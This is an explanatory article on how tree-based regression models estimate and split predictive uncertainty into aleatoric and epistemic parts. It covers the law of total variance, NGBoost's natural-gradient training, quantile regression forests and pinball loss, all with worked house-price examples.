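# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in tree-based regression, inside and outside the training domain

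## What are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and how is a predicted variance split between them?

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the target, the quantity that a model predicts, and would remain even if we knew the true function from the inputs to the target. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that function, and more data can reduce it. Some papers call the two parts data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. Their sum is the total uncertainty, which is the variance of the prediction.

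Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the usual tree-based models for predicting numbers from tables of data, such as house sales, sensor logs or insurance claims, and are often among the most accurate methods for this task. They normally return a single number for each input, with no indication of how far off it may be. Several extensions add a variance, and some also split it into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

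According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), "aleatoric" and "epistemic" first referred to two notions of probability, the stable frequency of an event and a degree of belief. Engineers then adopted the terms for risk and reliability analysis, and machine-learning researchers borrowed them in the 2010s. In a standard introduction, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the field had long treated uncertainty as almost a synonym for probability, until practical applications and safety requirements made it important to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

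### Trees, forests and boosting

A regression tree sorts the rows of a table into groups and predicts the average of each group. Boston University's course notes *Decision Tree and Random Forest Regression* give an example with six houses of 1,200, 1,400, 1,600, 1,800, 2,000 and 2,200 square feet, priced at 200, 220, 280, 300, 380 and 400 thousand dollars. Each node of the tree sends an input left or right depending on whether a feature is above or below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the algorithm tries the possible thresholds on every feature and keeps the one that leaves the smallest sum of squared differences between the prices and their group's average. A threshold of 1,900 square feet leaves a sum of 7,000, compared with 9,067 for 1,700 and 10,600 for 1,500, so the first node separates the two largest houses from the other four.

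The same search then runs inside each group. The four smaller houses split best at 1,500 square feet. If the tree stops there, it has three leaves, which are the final regions where every input gets the same output. The leaf averages are $210,000, $290,000 and $390,000. Any house between 1,500 and 1,900 square feet gets a prediction of $290,000, and a plot of predicted price against area looks like a staircase. A tree with ten leaves can output at most ten different numbers.

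A single tree is unstable, since removing one house from the table may change its thresholds. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging the predictions of many trees, none of which depends on another's output. The algorithm grows each tree on its own bootstrap sample, drawing as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. At each node, the tree can split on only a random subset of the features.

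Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but it grows them in sequence and adds them up. scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods*, part of the manual of a widely used Python library, puts the difference in terms of purpose: averaging independent models reduces their variance, while boosting tries to reduce the bias of the combined model. Each round applies the update

F_new(x) = F_old(x) + ε · h(x)

where F is the model so far, h is a new tree and ε is a small number, the learning rate. When the loss is squared error, the new tree fits the residuals, which are the errors the model still makes. With the six houses, boosting can start from the overall average of 296.7. The residual of the largest house is then 103.3. A tree with one threshold at 1,900 square feet has leaf values of −46.7 for the smaller houses and +93.3 for the larger ones. At a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction for the larger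 houses rises from 296.7 to 306.0, and the next tree fits what remains. After some hundreds of rounds the result is a boosted model. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known libraries for building one.

A tree from a random forest is a complete, if rough, model of house prices, whereas a later tree in a boosted model only corrects the trees before it. So when a method compares the predictions of a group of models, the members are individual trees for a random forest, but entire boosted models for boosting.

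### Two reasons to doubt a house price

Suppose that two houses have the same floor area and the same number of bedrooms, and that one sells for $270,000 and the other for $310,000. Perhaps one buyer loved the garden, or one seller had to move by June. The table has no column for either. In symbols, the price is

y = g(x) + noise

where x is the row of features and g(x) is the average price of all houses with those features. The variance of the noise is the aleatoric uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguishes homoscedastic noise, whose variance is the same for every input, from heteroscedastic noise, whose variance changes with x. House prices are likely to be heteroscedastic, since large villas vary more in price than small flats do.

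Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about g, which nobody observes directly. Suppose the house prices in a leaf have a standard deviation of $40,000, so the noise variance is 1,600 in squared thousands of dollars. If the leaf holds four independent sales, the variance of their average is 1,600 / 4 = 400. With 100 sales, it is 16. The predicted variance for the next sale is the noise variance plus the variance of the average, so it falls from 2,000 to 1,616. More sales reduce only the epistemic part, so the total can never fall below 1,600.

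"More data" here means more rows of the same quality. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, add that if the new rows are noisier than the old ones, epistemic uncertainty still falls in the region they cover, but aleatoric uncertainty there rises. Adding columns can also reduce epistemic uncertainty. In one of the paper's demonstrations, the target depends on two variables, and a model trained on 50 points with only one of the variables has a large epistemic uncertainty. Adding the missing variable reduces it substantially, and increasing the number of points to 100 reduces it further.

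Adding a column for the garden would likewise let a model learn some of the "noise" in house prices. The split between the two uncertainties therefore depends partly on which columns the data include. Nemani and colleagues list missing input features as a cause of epistemic uncertainty and inputs that lack predictive power as a cause of aleatoric uncertainty, but it is hard to draw a sharp line between these. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, whether an uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. For regression on a table, the workable convention is to hold the columns fixed and define aleatoric uncertainty as the spread in the target that remains given those columns.

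Splitting the variance is useful because the two parts call for different responses. A mortgage lender who finds high epistemic uncertainty for rural houses can collect data on more rural sales. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, more data will not reduce it, and the lender has to allow for the risk by lending a smaller share of the price.

A converted windmill may resemble nothing in the table, and a good uncertainty estimate should be higher for it. Only the epistemic part should increase, because an unfamiliar type of building doesn't necessarily have noisy prices. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this expectation in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They sorted the rows of 13 datasets by distance from the centre of the data, cut them into five shells, and in one version of the test left the outermost shell out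 of the training data. They had generated the targets, so they knew the noise variance at every point, and it did not depend on where the training rows lay. Leaving out the shell should therefore raise the correct epistemic uncertainty there without changing the correct aleatoric uncertainty.

An aleatoric estimate for the windmill is also doubtful. As Valdenegro-Toro points out, a model learns the noise level from data, so there is no reason to expect the estimate to hold where there are no data. The definition of epistemic uncertainty does not guarantee that tree models' estimates of it rise for such inputs, so this has to be tested.

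### The law of total variance

In an ensemble of M members, member m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for a given input. The combined prediction is the distribution of a value y obtained by choosing a member at random, each with probability 1/M, and drawing y from that member's distribution. The mean of y is μ̄, the average of the member means.

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. For a single member this gives

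mean of y² = σₘ² + μₘ²

and averaging over all members gives

mean of y² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ μₘ²

Subtracting μ̄² yields the variance of the combined prediction:

Var(y) = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + [ (1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ̄² ]

The bracket is again a mean of squares minus the square of a mean, so it is the variance of the member means. The result is the law of total variance:

**total = mean of the variances (aleatoric) + variance of the means (epistemic)**

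Suppose three members predict the price of the same house, in tens of thousands of dollars. Their means are 10, 12 and 14, and their variances are 4, 5 and 6.

- The average of the means is 12. The squared deviations from it are 4, 0 and 4, and their average is 2.67, the epistemic part.
- The average of the variances is 5, the aleatoric part.
- The total is 7.67.

Computing the total variance directly gives the same answer. The mean squares of the three members are 4 + 100 = 104, 5 + 144 = 149 and 6 + 196 = 202. Their average is 151.67, and subtracting the squared overall mean gives 151.67 − 144 = 7.67. The two components add up to this total only if the variance of the means is calculated with M in the denominator. Many statistics packages divide by M − 1 by default, which would give 4 here instead of 2.67.

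If the split in the example is right, even unlimited data would reduce the variance only from 7.67 to 5, and the standard deviation from about $27,700 to about $22,400.

CatBoost's documentation page *Uncertainty* gives this formula for groups of boosted models. According to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), Depeweg and colleagues first proposed separating the two uncertainties this way in 2018, and the approach has mainly been used in regression.

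An ensemble can have infinitely many members. In a Bayesian model, the averages run over the posterior, a probability distribution over all the models that the data leave plausible. Nemani and colleagues derive the split for a linear model with two coefficients, where the epistemic part is a quadratic expression in the two inputs and the aleatoric part is the constant noise variance. If the coefficients are uncorrelated, each has a posterior standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise variance is 1, then the epistemic variance is 0.5 at the input (1, 1) and 50 at (10, 10). In a linear model, the epistemic part grows without limit as the input moves away from zero. This growth comes from the linear form of the members and is not guaranteed by the law of total variance.

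### What the identity does and does not require

Valdenegro-Toro states the split for members that each predict a normal distribution, but the derivation needs only means and variances. It therefore also holds for skewed, lumpy or heavy-tailed distributions, as long as the variance is finite. Normality matters when the variance is used to build an interval. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations contains 95% of a normal distribution, but it may contain more or less of another one.

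The identity is arithmetic and holds for any set of members, but labeling its parts "aleatoric" and "epistemic" is a further claim. Three copies of the same model have an epistemic part of exactly zero, even if their training table had only five rows. The variance of the means measures epistemic uncertainty only if the members are a fair sample of the functions that are plausible given the data, which depends on how the members were made.

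In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) describe the simplest way to build an ensemble, which is to train several boosted models on random subsets of the rows with different random seeds. They write that there is no guarantee about how well such an ensemble approximates the posterior. According to Wizgall and colleagues, the spread of the members equals the true epistemic uncertainty only if the inference is exact and the assumptions about the data are correct. They also note that no definition of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is universally accepted.

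This can fail when the model is too rigid. Suppose every member is a tree with a single threshold near 1,900 square feet. All of them will predict about 250 for both the 1,200-square-foot house, whose price is 200, and the 1,800-square-foot house, whose price is 300. Because the members agree closely, the epistemic part is small, even though each prediction is off by about 50.

### Entropy instead of variance

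One can split entropy instead of variance. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and is the average negative logarithm of its density. The entropy of the combined prediction equals the average entropy of the members (the aleatoric part) plus the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member (the epistemic part). This split is easy to compute for classification, where a prediction is a short list of probabilities, and CatBoost uses it there.

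Mutual information can detect disagreement between ensemble members that variance misses. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) gives both splits and notes that the variance split uses only second moments. If two members predict the same mean and variance, but one distribution has a single peak and the other has two, the variance of their means is zero while the mutual information is positive. Malinin and colleagues add that variance depends on the scale of the target, which can cause trouble if predictions for unfamiliar inputs are on a very different scale from the rest.

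Regression seldom uses entropy because the combined prediction is a mixture of distributions, and the entropy of a mixture of normal distributions has no closed form. In the example with means 10, 12 and 14, if the members are normal, their average entropy is 2.22 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The mixture's entropy is at most 2.44 nats, the entropy of a normal distribution with the same variance, 7.67. The epistemic part is the difference, so it is at most 0.22 nats. A more precise value requires numerical integration or sampling for every input, whereas splitting the variance takes only simple arithmetic.

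### Which tree methods estimate which part

If a single model outputs one distribution per input, its variance can cover only the aleatoric part, because there are no other models to compare its predictions with. Examples are NGBoost, a boosted model that outputs a mean and a variance, and quantile forests, which output percentiles of the target. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) limits the intended use of its forests to aleatoric uncertainty.

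An ensemble whose members each predict only a single number gives no estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because no member learns a noise level. For example, one model in *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) is a group of 200 random forests with 100 trees each, and the spread of the 200 predictions serves as the epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) represent the unknown function as a sum of trees and produce a posterior over such sums. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) uses the posterior variance to measure uncertainty about the function.

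| Method | Part it estimates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted model, one number per input | Neither | Malinin and colleagues |
| NGBoost | Aleatoric | Malinin and colleagues |
| Quantile forest | Aleatoric | *Tomographic Quantile Forests* |
| Group of random forests, spread of predictions | Epistemic | *Modelling magnetic material properties* |
| BART, posterior variance of the function | Epistemic | *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* |
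| CatBoost, kernel gradient boosting | Epistemic | Wizgall and colleagues |
| Group of NGBoost models | Both | Wizgall and colleagues |
| Group of CatBoost models with predicted variances | Both | CatBoost |

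## How do boosted trees learn the noise level when the noise is assumed to be normal?

März and Kneib (2022) point out in *Distributional Gradient Boosting Machines* that training on squared error, as ordinary boosted models do, amounts to assuming normal noise with the same variance everywhere. A model of house prices would then give a villa and a small flat the same margin of error. To learn a noise level that changes with the input, a boosted model needs a second output.

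*NGBoost* (Duan, Avati and colleagues, 2019) boosts two outputs together: the mean μ of a normal distribution and the logarithm of its standard deviation, log σ. The CatBoost library offers a similar method with the same two outputs through its RMSEWithUncertainty loss function. The logarithm is convenient because a sum of leaf values can be negative, but exponentiating it always gives a positive σ.

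### The loss

For a row with target y, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a normal distribution is

NLL = log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log 2π

A good prediction gives the observed value a high probability density and so has a low NLL. CatBoost's *Regression*, the library's reference page on loss functions, defines RMSEWithUncertainty as the average NLL over the rows, with optional row weights. The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training.

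As σ grows, one of the other two terms rises and the other falls. For example, the two cheapest of the six houses sold for 200 and 220 thousand dollars. With a predicted mean of 210, their average NLL, leaving out the constant, is 2.80 at σ = 10, 3.61 at σ = 5 and 3.12 at σ = 20. The minimum is at σ = 10, where the variance equals the average squared error. Halving σ from 10 raises the loss by 0.81, while doubling it raises the loss by only 0.32, so the loss penalizes overconfidence more than excess caution.

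### One round of training

A new tree in a boosted model fits the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss changes as each output changes. The ordinary gradient of the normal NLL is

- for μ: (μ − y) / σ²
- for log σ: 1 − ((y − μ)/σ)²

Both methods use the natural gradient instead. Moving a mean by 1 barely changes a normal distribution with σ = 100, but it changes one with σ = 0.1 almost completely. The natural gradient therefore measures the length of a step by how far the distribution moves, and not by how far the two numbers move. To compute it, one multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. For μ and log σ this matrix is diagonal, with entries 1/σ² and 2. The natural gradient is then

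- for μ: μ − y
- for log σ: ½ − ½((y − μ)/σ)²

Suppose the model currently predicts μ = 10 and σ = 2 for a row whose target is 14. The error is two standard deviations, so the natural gradient is −4 for μ and ½ − 2 = −1.5 for log σ. Training moves against the gradient, so a step of 0.1 raises μ to 10.4 and log σ from 0.693 to 0.843, which makes σ about 2.32. The mean moves towards the target, and the distribution widens because the error was larger than the predicted σ.

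The ordinary gradient for the same row is −1 for μ and −3 for log σ, and the same step gives μ = 10.1 and σ = 2.70. Both steps lower the row's NLL from 3.61 to 2.96, but the natural gradient does so mostly by correcting the mean, while the ordinary gradient does so mostly by increasing σ.

In a real model many rows share a leaf, so each row moves by its leaf's average gradient rather than its own. NGBoost begins with the single normal distribution that best fits all the targets, which for the six houses has μ = 296.7 and σ = 74.3. In each round it computes each row's natural gradient and fits one tree to the μ components and another to the log σ components. It then chooses one scaling factor for both trees, starting at 1 and halving it until the total loss falls. Finally, it multiplies the trees' outputs by this factor and by a learning rate, typically 0.1 or 0.01, and subtracts the result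 from the current predictions.

If each tree has one threshold, both trees split the six houses at 1,900 square feet. At a learning rate of 0.1, the four smaller houses move to μ = 292.0 and σ = 73.2, and the two larger ones to μ = 306.0 and σ = 76.6. The new means match those from squared-error boosting, because the natural gradient for μ is the residual with its sign reversed. The noise estimate for the large houses rises at first only because their prices are far from the starting mean. As the mean approaches their prices, their squared errors shrink and σ falls.

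Malinin and colleagues implemented the same natural gradient in CatBoost, but their version builds one tree per round to predict both the mean and the noise, so the two must share the same split thresholds. CatBoost and NGBoost performed similarly across ten benchmark datasets. On the protein dataset, CatBoost had a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 2.73 against 2.81 for NGBoost, while on the small yacht dataset NGBoost led with 0.20 against 0.41.

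### Why the natural gradient trains better

The ordinary gradient depends on the units of the target. With prices in thousands of dollars, the starting variance for the six houses is 5,522, and the ordinary gradient for μ at the most expensive house is −103.3 / 5,522 = −0.019. A step of 0.1 raises that house's predicted price by about two dollars, but cuts σ for the $300,000 house by almost 10%. With prices in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the same step raises the expensive house's predicted price by $18,700. The natural gradient raises it by $10,300 in either case. Multiplying both gradients by a common factor doesn't correct the imbalance between μ and log σ, because it scales both steps equally.

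Duan and colleagues use a toy dataset to show another problem with the ordinary gradient. Some rows lie close to the starting mean, as the houses at 280 and 300 thousand do here. The model shrinks the variance of these rows much faster than it corrects the means of the others, so it overfits the middle of the data and underfits both ends. The natural gradient balances the updates better.

They also trained versions of NGBoost with one component changed and compared the NLL on held-out rows:

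| Dataset (rows) | NGBoost, natural gradient | Ordinary gradient | Constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing (506) | 2.43 | 3.17 | 2.79 |
| Energy (768) | 0.60 | 3.24 | 0.68 |
| Yacht (308) | 0.20 | 3.29 | 2.02 |
| Kin8nm (8,192) | −0.49 | −0.52 | −0.37 |
| Power (9,568) | 2.79 | 3.79 | 2.66 |

The natural gradient beat the ordinary one on nine of the ten datasets. On seven of the ten, a model trained with the ordinary gradient did worse when its variance could change with the inputs than when its variance was constant. Some of the gaps between NGBoost and the constant-variance model are small compared with the variation between data splits (on the Energy data, a gap of 0.08 against a standard error of 0.45).

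Second-order boosting, which divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, did worst, with an NLL of 4.11 on the yacht data. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the loss not being convex in μ and log σ. The curvature with respect to log σ is 2((y − μ)/σ)², which is nearly zero for a row close to its predicted mean, so dividing by it produces an enormous step. The natural gradient, by contrast, can lower log σ by at most ½ per unit step. The problem matters in practice because XGBoost and LightGBM take second-order steps.

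Learning the noise reduces accuracy. scikit-learn's ordinary gradient boosting had a lower root mean squared error than NGBoost on nine of the ten datasets (for example, 2.46 against 2.94 on Boston housing) and tied on the tenth.

### What the normal assumption does

The procedure relies on normality in three ways, and one can fail while the others hold. The assumption determines the loss function, lets μ and σ describe the noise completely, and converts σ into an interval, μ ± 1.96σ for 95%.

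For a given input, the expected NLL depends on the noise only through the average squared error, so the true mean and variance minimize it whatever the shape of the noise, provided the variance is finite. A boosted model can therefore learn the correct variance even for skewed prices. Duan and colleagues leave open whether NGBoost converges to the right mean and variance when the assumed distribution is wrong.

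The fitted normal distribution and its interval can mislead even when the mean and standard deviation are correct. If a leaf holds ten similar houses, nine of which sold for $200,000 and one for $300,000, the mean is $210,000 and the standard deviation is $30,000. The 95% interval then runs from $151,000 to $269,000. It contains the nine cheaper sales but misses the $300,000 one, and its lower end is almost $50,000 below any sale. A lender who used this interval would be too pessimistic about low prices and would overlook the possibility of a high one.

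A normal distribution can be a useless description of noise that has two peaks. If five of the houses sold unrenovated for $200,000 and five sold renovated for $400,000, the fitted distribution has its highest density at $300,000, although no house sold at that price. Its central interval from $233,000 to $367,000 should contain half of the sales but contains none.

Heavy tails (frequent extreme values) also disturb training. A row ten standard deviations from its mean has a natural gradient of −49.5 for log σ, compared with −1.5 for a row two standard deviations away. One such sale among a hundred in a leaf eventually raises σ by about 41% for the whole leaf. *Additive Model Boosting* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2025) shows that boosting the variance of a normal distribution can diverge if the learning rate is large, because the curvature of the loss has no global upper bound. Outliers also distort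 the predicted mean. In the simulations of *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026), standard XGBoost was not robust to them, even with its built-in pseudo-Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors.

NGBoost can also train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole cumulative distribution with the observed value and reacts less strongly to extreme errors. With this loss, it still predicts a normal distribution.

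A mixture of normal distributions is generally not normal, so a normal interval can be wrong for an ensemble even when its variance is correct. If two members predict means of 0 and 10, each with σ = 1, the law of total variance gives a variance of 1 + 25 = 26, and the 95% normal interval runs from about −5 to 15. The central 95% of the mixture lies between about −1.6 and 11.6, so the normal interval is about 50% wider than necessary. The difference is negligible when the members nearly agree.

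### Noise estimates that are too small, and too large

The model learns σ from its errors on the training rows, and these are smaller than its errors on new rows. In a leaf with four sales and a noise variance of 1,600, the expected mean squared distance from the leaf's average is only 1,200, because that average is calculated from the same four prices.

Further training makes this worse. Because each new tree can choose a different threshold, even trees with one threshold can eventually reproduce all six house prices exactly. Every residual is then zero, and the natural gradient for log σ is ½ for every row in every round. At a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred such rounds would reduce σ from $74,300 to about $500. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same collapse in large neural networks, where the predicted variances fall to near zero unless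 held-out data are used to correct them.

The usual way to keep the predicted variances from shrinking too far is to stop early. Duan and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training rows, choose the number of rounds with the best likelihood on them and then retrain on everything. The xgboost-distribution library, which fits distributions with XGBoost, stops early on a tenth of the rows in its benchmarks. Held-out data reveal shrinking variances because the negative log-likelihood rises steeply when the model is overconfident. However, the mean and the noise share one stopping point, and the best round for the mean may not be the best for the noise.

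Another option is to correct the variance after training. Brophy and Lowd (2022), in *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees*, found that the variances of several boosting methods were systematically too large or too small on some datasets. Multiplying these variances by a factor tuned on validation data, or adding a constant, consistently improved the probabilistic predictions. Jordahn and colleagues go further with neural networks by training the mean alone, freezing it, and fitting the variance on held-out data. One could do the same with trees.

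A variance fitted on held-out rows measures the size of the errors but doesn't separate noise from errors in the predicted mean. With a single threshold at 1,900 square feet, the best σ for the four smaller houses is about $41,000. Adding a second threshold at 1,500 reduces it to $10,000, although the sales are as noisy as before. Most of the $41,000 came from the difference in floor area, which the single-threshold model could not represent, so the fitted σ included it as noise.

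A large variance can in turn prevent the model from correcting an error in the mean. The ordinary gradient divides the error of the mean by σ², so a row with an error of 4 contributes 1 when σ = 2 but only 0.25 when σ = 4. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on a simple sine curve with very little noise. With squared error, it reached the best fit in 100,000 updates. With the normal NLL, the fit was still poor after ten million, because the network had assigned a high variance to the parts of the curve it had not yet learned, which kept reducing their weight. On data from a simulated sliding object, the rows given little weight were the most important to predict, since they recorded the physical interactions.

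Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each row's gradient by σ^(2β). A β of 0 gives the ordinary gradient, a β of 1 removes the variance from the correction of the mean, and 0.5 was generally the best compromise. At β = 1 the gradient values for the mean and variance are μ − y and ½ − ½((y − μ)/σ)². These are the same expressions as in the natural gradient, except that the network applies the second to the variance instead of its logarithm. A high σ therefore does not slow the correction of the mean in NGBoost and CatBoost. It is also disputed how often this slowdown matters in neural networks. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not observe it, and found that many existing methods did well if they trained until the mean converged and then recalibrated the variance on held-out data.

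Boosting has a related problem when it uses a fixed step length and updates only one parameter per round. *Adaptive Step-Length Selection in Gradient Boosting for Generalized Additive Models* (2021) describes how such algorithms can update the mean far more often than the variance, or the reverse, and leave the less updated parameter underfitted when boosting stops. Choosing a new step length in each round balances the updates.

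### Other distributions

The same procedure works for other distributions, as long as the density has a few parameters and a gradient for each of them. NGBoost supports other distribution families, and *XGBoostLSS* (März, 2019) extends XGBoost to continuous, discrete and mixed distributions. März and Kneib later combined XGBoost and LightGBM in one framework, which grows a separate tree for each parameter in every round.

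A log-normal distribution suits prices, which are positive and skewed. If log price is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the median price is $300,000, the 95% interval runs from $167,000 to $540,000, so it extends further above the median than below it. The simplest way to fit a log-normal distribution is to train a normal model on the logarithm of the target.

A Student's t distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so an outlier pulls less on the mean. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2, the ordinary gradient with respect to the mean has size 0.57 for an error of 4 and 0.10 for an error of 40. For a normal distribution with σ = 2, the corresponding sizes are 1 and 10.

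The user has to choose the distribution family before training, usually by comparing several on held-out data. For example, *Data-Driven Approach to Model the Influence of Magnetic Geometry* (2025) uses LightGBMLSS, the LightGBM version of the method, to predict how well the magnetic field of a stellarator (a type of fusion reactor) confines particles. The candidates included normal, Student's t, gamma, Cauchy and log-normal distributions, and then mixtures of normal distributions, which can have more than one peak.

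If no standard family fits, März and Kneib offer normalizing flows. A flow starts from a simple distribution, such as the standard normal, and transforms it with an increasing function whose coefficients the trees predict. The resulting distribution can take almost any shape. Quantile and instance-based methods do not require choosing a family.

### Why one model has no epistemic term

A single boosted model covers only aleatoric uncertainty, even with a distribution that fits the noise better. Skewness and tail weight, like σ, describe how the target varies around one fitted function. März and Kneib accordingly limit their framework to aleatoric uncertainty.

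In the leaf with a noise variance of 1,600, the correct variance for the next sale is 2,000 if the leaf holds four earlier sales and 1,616 if it holds 100. A model that learns σ from the leaf's training residuals would arrive, on average, at variances of 1,200 and 1,584. It would predict less uncertainty with four sales than with 100, when it should predict more. Early stopping and recalibration can raise both estimates, but a single correction factor for the whole table raises them in proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

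Besides groups of models, Wizgall and colleagues tested a version of NGBoost that does estimate epistemic uncertainty. Its trees predict the four parameters of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about the mean and the variance.

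## How can trees describe noise without assuming a normal distribution?

The training outcomes in a leaf are a small sample of the noise. If a leaf contains ten similar houses, of which nine sold for $200,000 and one for $300,000, an ordinary tree keeps only their average price. A tree that keeps all ten prices has a distribution of roughly the right shape, and nobody has to choose a family of distributions before training.

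### Quantile regression forests

Meinshausen (2006) turned this observation into a method in *Quantile Regression Forests*. A quantile is the value that a given share of outcomes does not exceed, so nine in ten similar houses sell for no more than the 0.9-quantile of price. If F(y | x) is the probability that the target is at most y for an input x, the α-quantile is the smallest y for which F(y | x) reaches α.

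The derivation starts from the forest's ordinary prediction. In each tree the input x lands in one leaf, and the tree predicts the average target there. This is a weighted average over the whole training table, in which row i has the weight

wᵢ(x, t) = 1 / (number of rows in the leaf) if row i is in the leaf of tree t, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging these weights over all trees gives one weight wᵢ(x) per row, and the forest's prediction is Σ wᵢ(x) yᵢ. The probability that the target is at most y is also a mean, namely that of an indicator which equals 1 if the target is at most y and 0 if it is not. The forest can therefore estimate it with the same weights:

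F(y | x) = Σ wᵢ(x) · 1{yᵢ ≤ y}

Suppose a forest has two trees. An input lands in a leaf with the targets 3, 5 and 9 in the first tree and in a leaf with the targets 5 and 7 in the second.

| Target | Weight in tree 1 | Weight in tree 2 | Average weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 0.583 |
| 7 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.833 |
| 9 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |

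The running total first reaches 0.5 at the target 5, so the median is 5. It is still below 0.9 at 7, so the 0.9-quantile is the next target, 9. The weighted mean is 5.83, the same as the average of the two trees' predictions, 5.67 and 6.

For the leaf with ten house prices, the 0.025- and 0.975-quantiles are $200,000 and $300,000, so the 95% interval contains every sale. The normal interval for the same leaf missed the most expensive one. If five of ten houses sold for $200,000 and five for $400,000, the forest puts half of the weight on each price, so the predicted distribution has both peaks. An interval between two quantiles would still include the prices in between, where no house sold, so the whole distribution is more useful when there are several peaks.

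Meinshausen proved that the estimated distribution converges to the true one as the table grows, provided, among other conditions, that the number of rows in each leaf keeps growing while their share of the table shrinks to zero. He compared the forest with linear quantile regression and single quantile trees at seven quantile levels on five small datasets, including Boston housing and ozone levels. No competitor was significantly better than the forest on any dataset. The intervals varied strongly in width from row to row, and on some days the forest could predict the next day's ozone level about five times as accurately as on others.

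The method needs more memory than an ordinary forest. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) points out that the method must store the contents of every leaf, instead of one average per leaf, and recompute the distribution for each new input.

The trees in an ordinary quantile forest choose thresholds that separate different averages, so they can also miss a change in the noise that doesn't affect the average. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* gives an example in which the target's mean is always 0 but its standard deviation jumps from 1 to 3 when one feature crosses zero. The other 39 features are irrelevant. An ordinary quantile forest trained on 1,500 such rows estimates the quantiles poorly, because no threshold on the relevant feature improves the predicted mean.

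The paper's remedy, QRF++, trains the forest to predict the target along with its sine and cosine at several scales. Suppose the target follows a standard normal distribution on one side of a threshold and equals −π or +π with equal probability on the other. Its mean is 0 on both sides, but the mean of its cosine falls from 0.61 to −1, so splitting there greatly reduces the error in predicting the cosine. QRF++ recovered the quantiles on all four synthetic datasets, including two with constant mean and variance. On three real datasets (concrete strength, diabetes progression and airfoil noise), it performed about as well as the ordinary quantile forest, so the ordinary forest's weakness may seldom matter in practice.

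### Boosting one quantile at a time

A boosted model has no leaf full of original targets to read quantiles from, since its later trees fit residuals. It can, however, learn a quantile directly if the loss function is changed. The pinball loss for a prediction q and a target y is

- α (y − q) if y is above q
- (1 − α)(q − y) if y is at or below q

With α = 0.9, predicting $10,000 too little costs nine times as much as predicting $10,000 too much, which pushes the prediction upward. It stops at the right place because raising q by a small amount adds (1 − α) to the loss for every target below q and removes α for every target above it. The expected change is

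(1 − α) F(q) − α (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − α

and this is zero where F(q) = α, which defines the α-quantile. With the weights from the two-tree example and α = 0.9, the average loss is 0.45 at q = 7, 0.38 at q = 8 and 0.32 at q = 9, so the minimum is again at 9.

The gradient of the quantile loss depends only on whether a target lies above or below the prediction, so a sale at ten times the usual price contributes the same gradient as one slightly above the prediction. This makes the fit robust to outliers, but each model estimates only one quantile. A 95% interval therefore takes two models, and a full distribution takes dozens.

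Separately trained quantile models can also contradict each other. For the same house, the 0.90-quantile model may predict $410,000 and the 0.95-quantile model $405,000, although a distribution's 0.95-quantile can't be lower than its 0.90-quantile. Sorting the predictions restores the order but does not show which model was wrong. A quantile forest avoids such crossings because it takes all quantiles from the same estimated distribution.

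On small datasets, high quantiles also tend to come out too low and low quantiles too high, which makes the intervals too narrow. Suppose a leaf holds nine independent sales from the same distribution. The price that minimizes the pinball loss for the 0.95-quantile is the largest of the nine. A tenth sale is equally likely to take any rank among the ten, so it exceeds that price with probability 1/10. The estimate is therefore only a 0.90-quantile on average.

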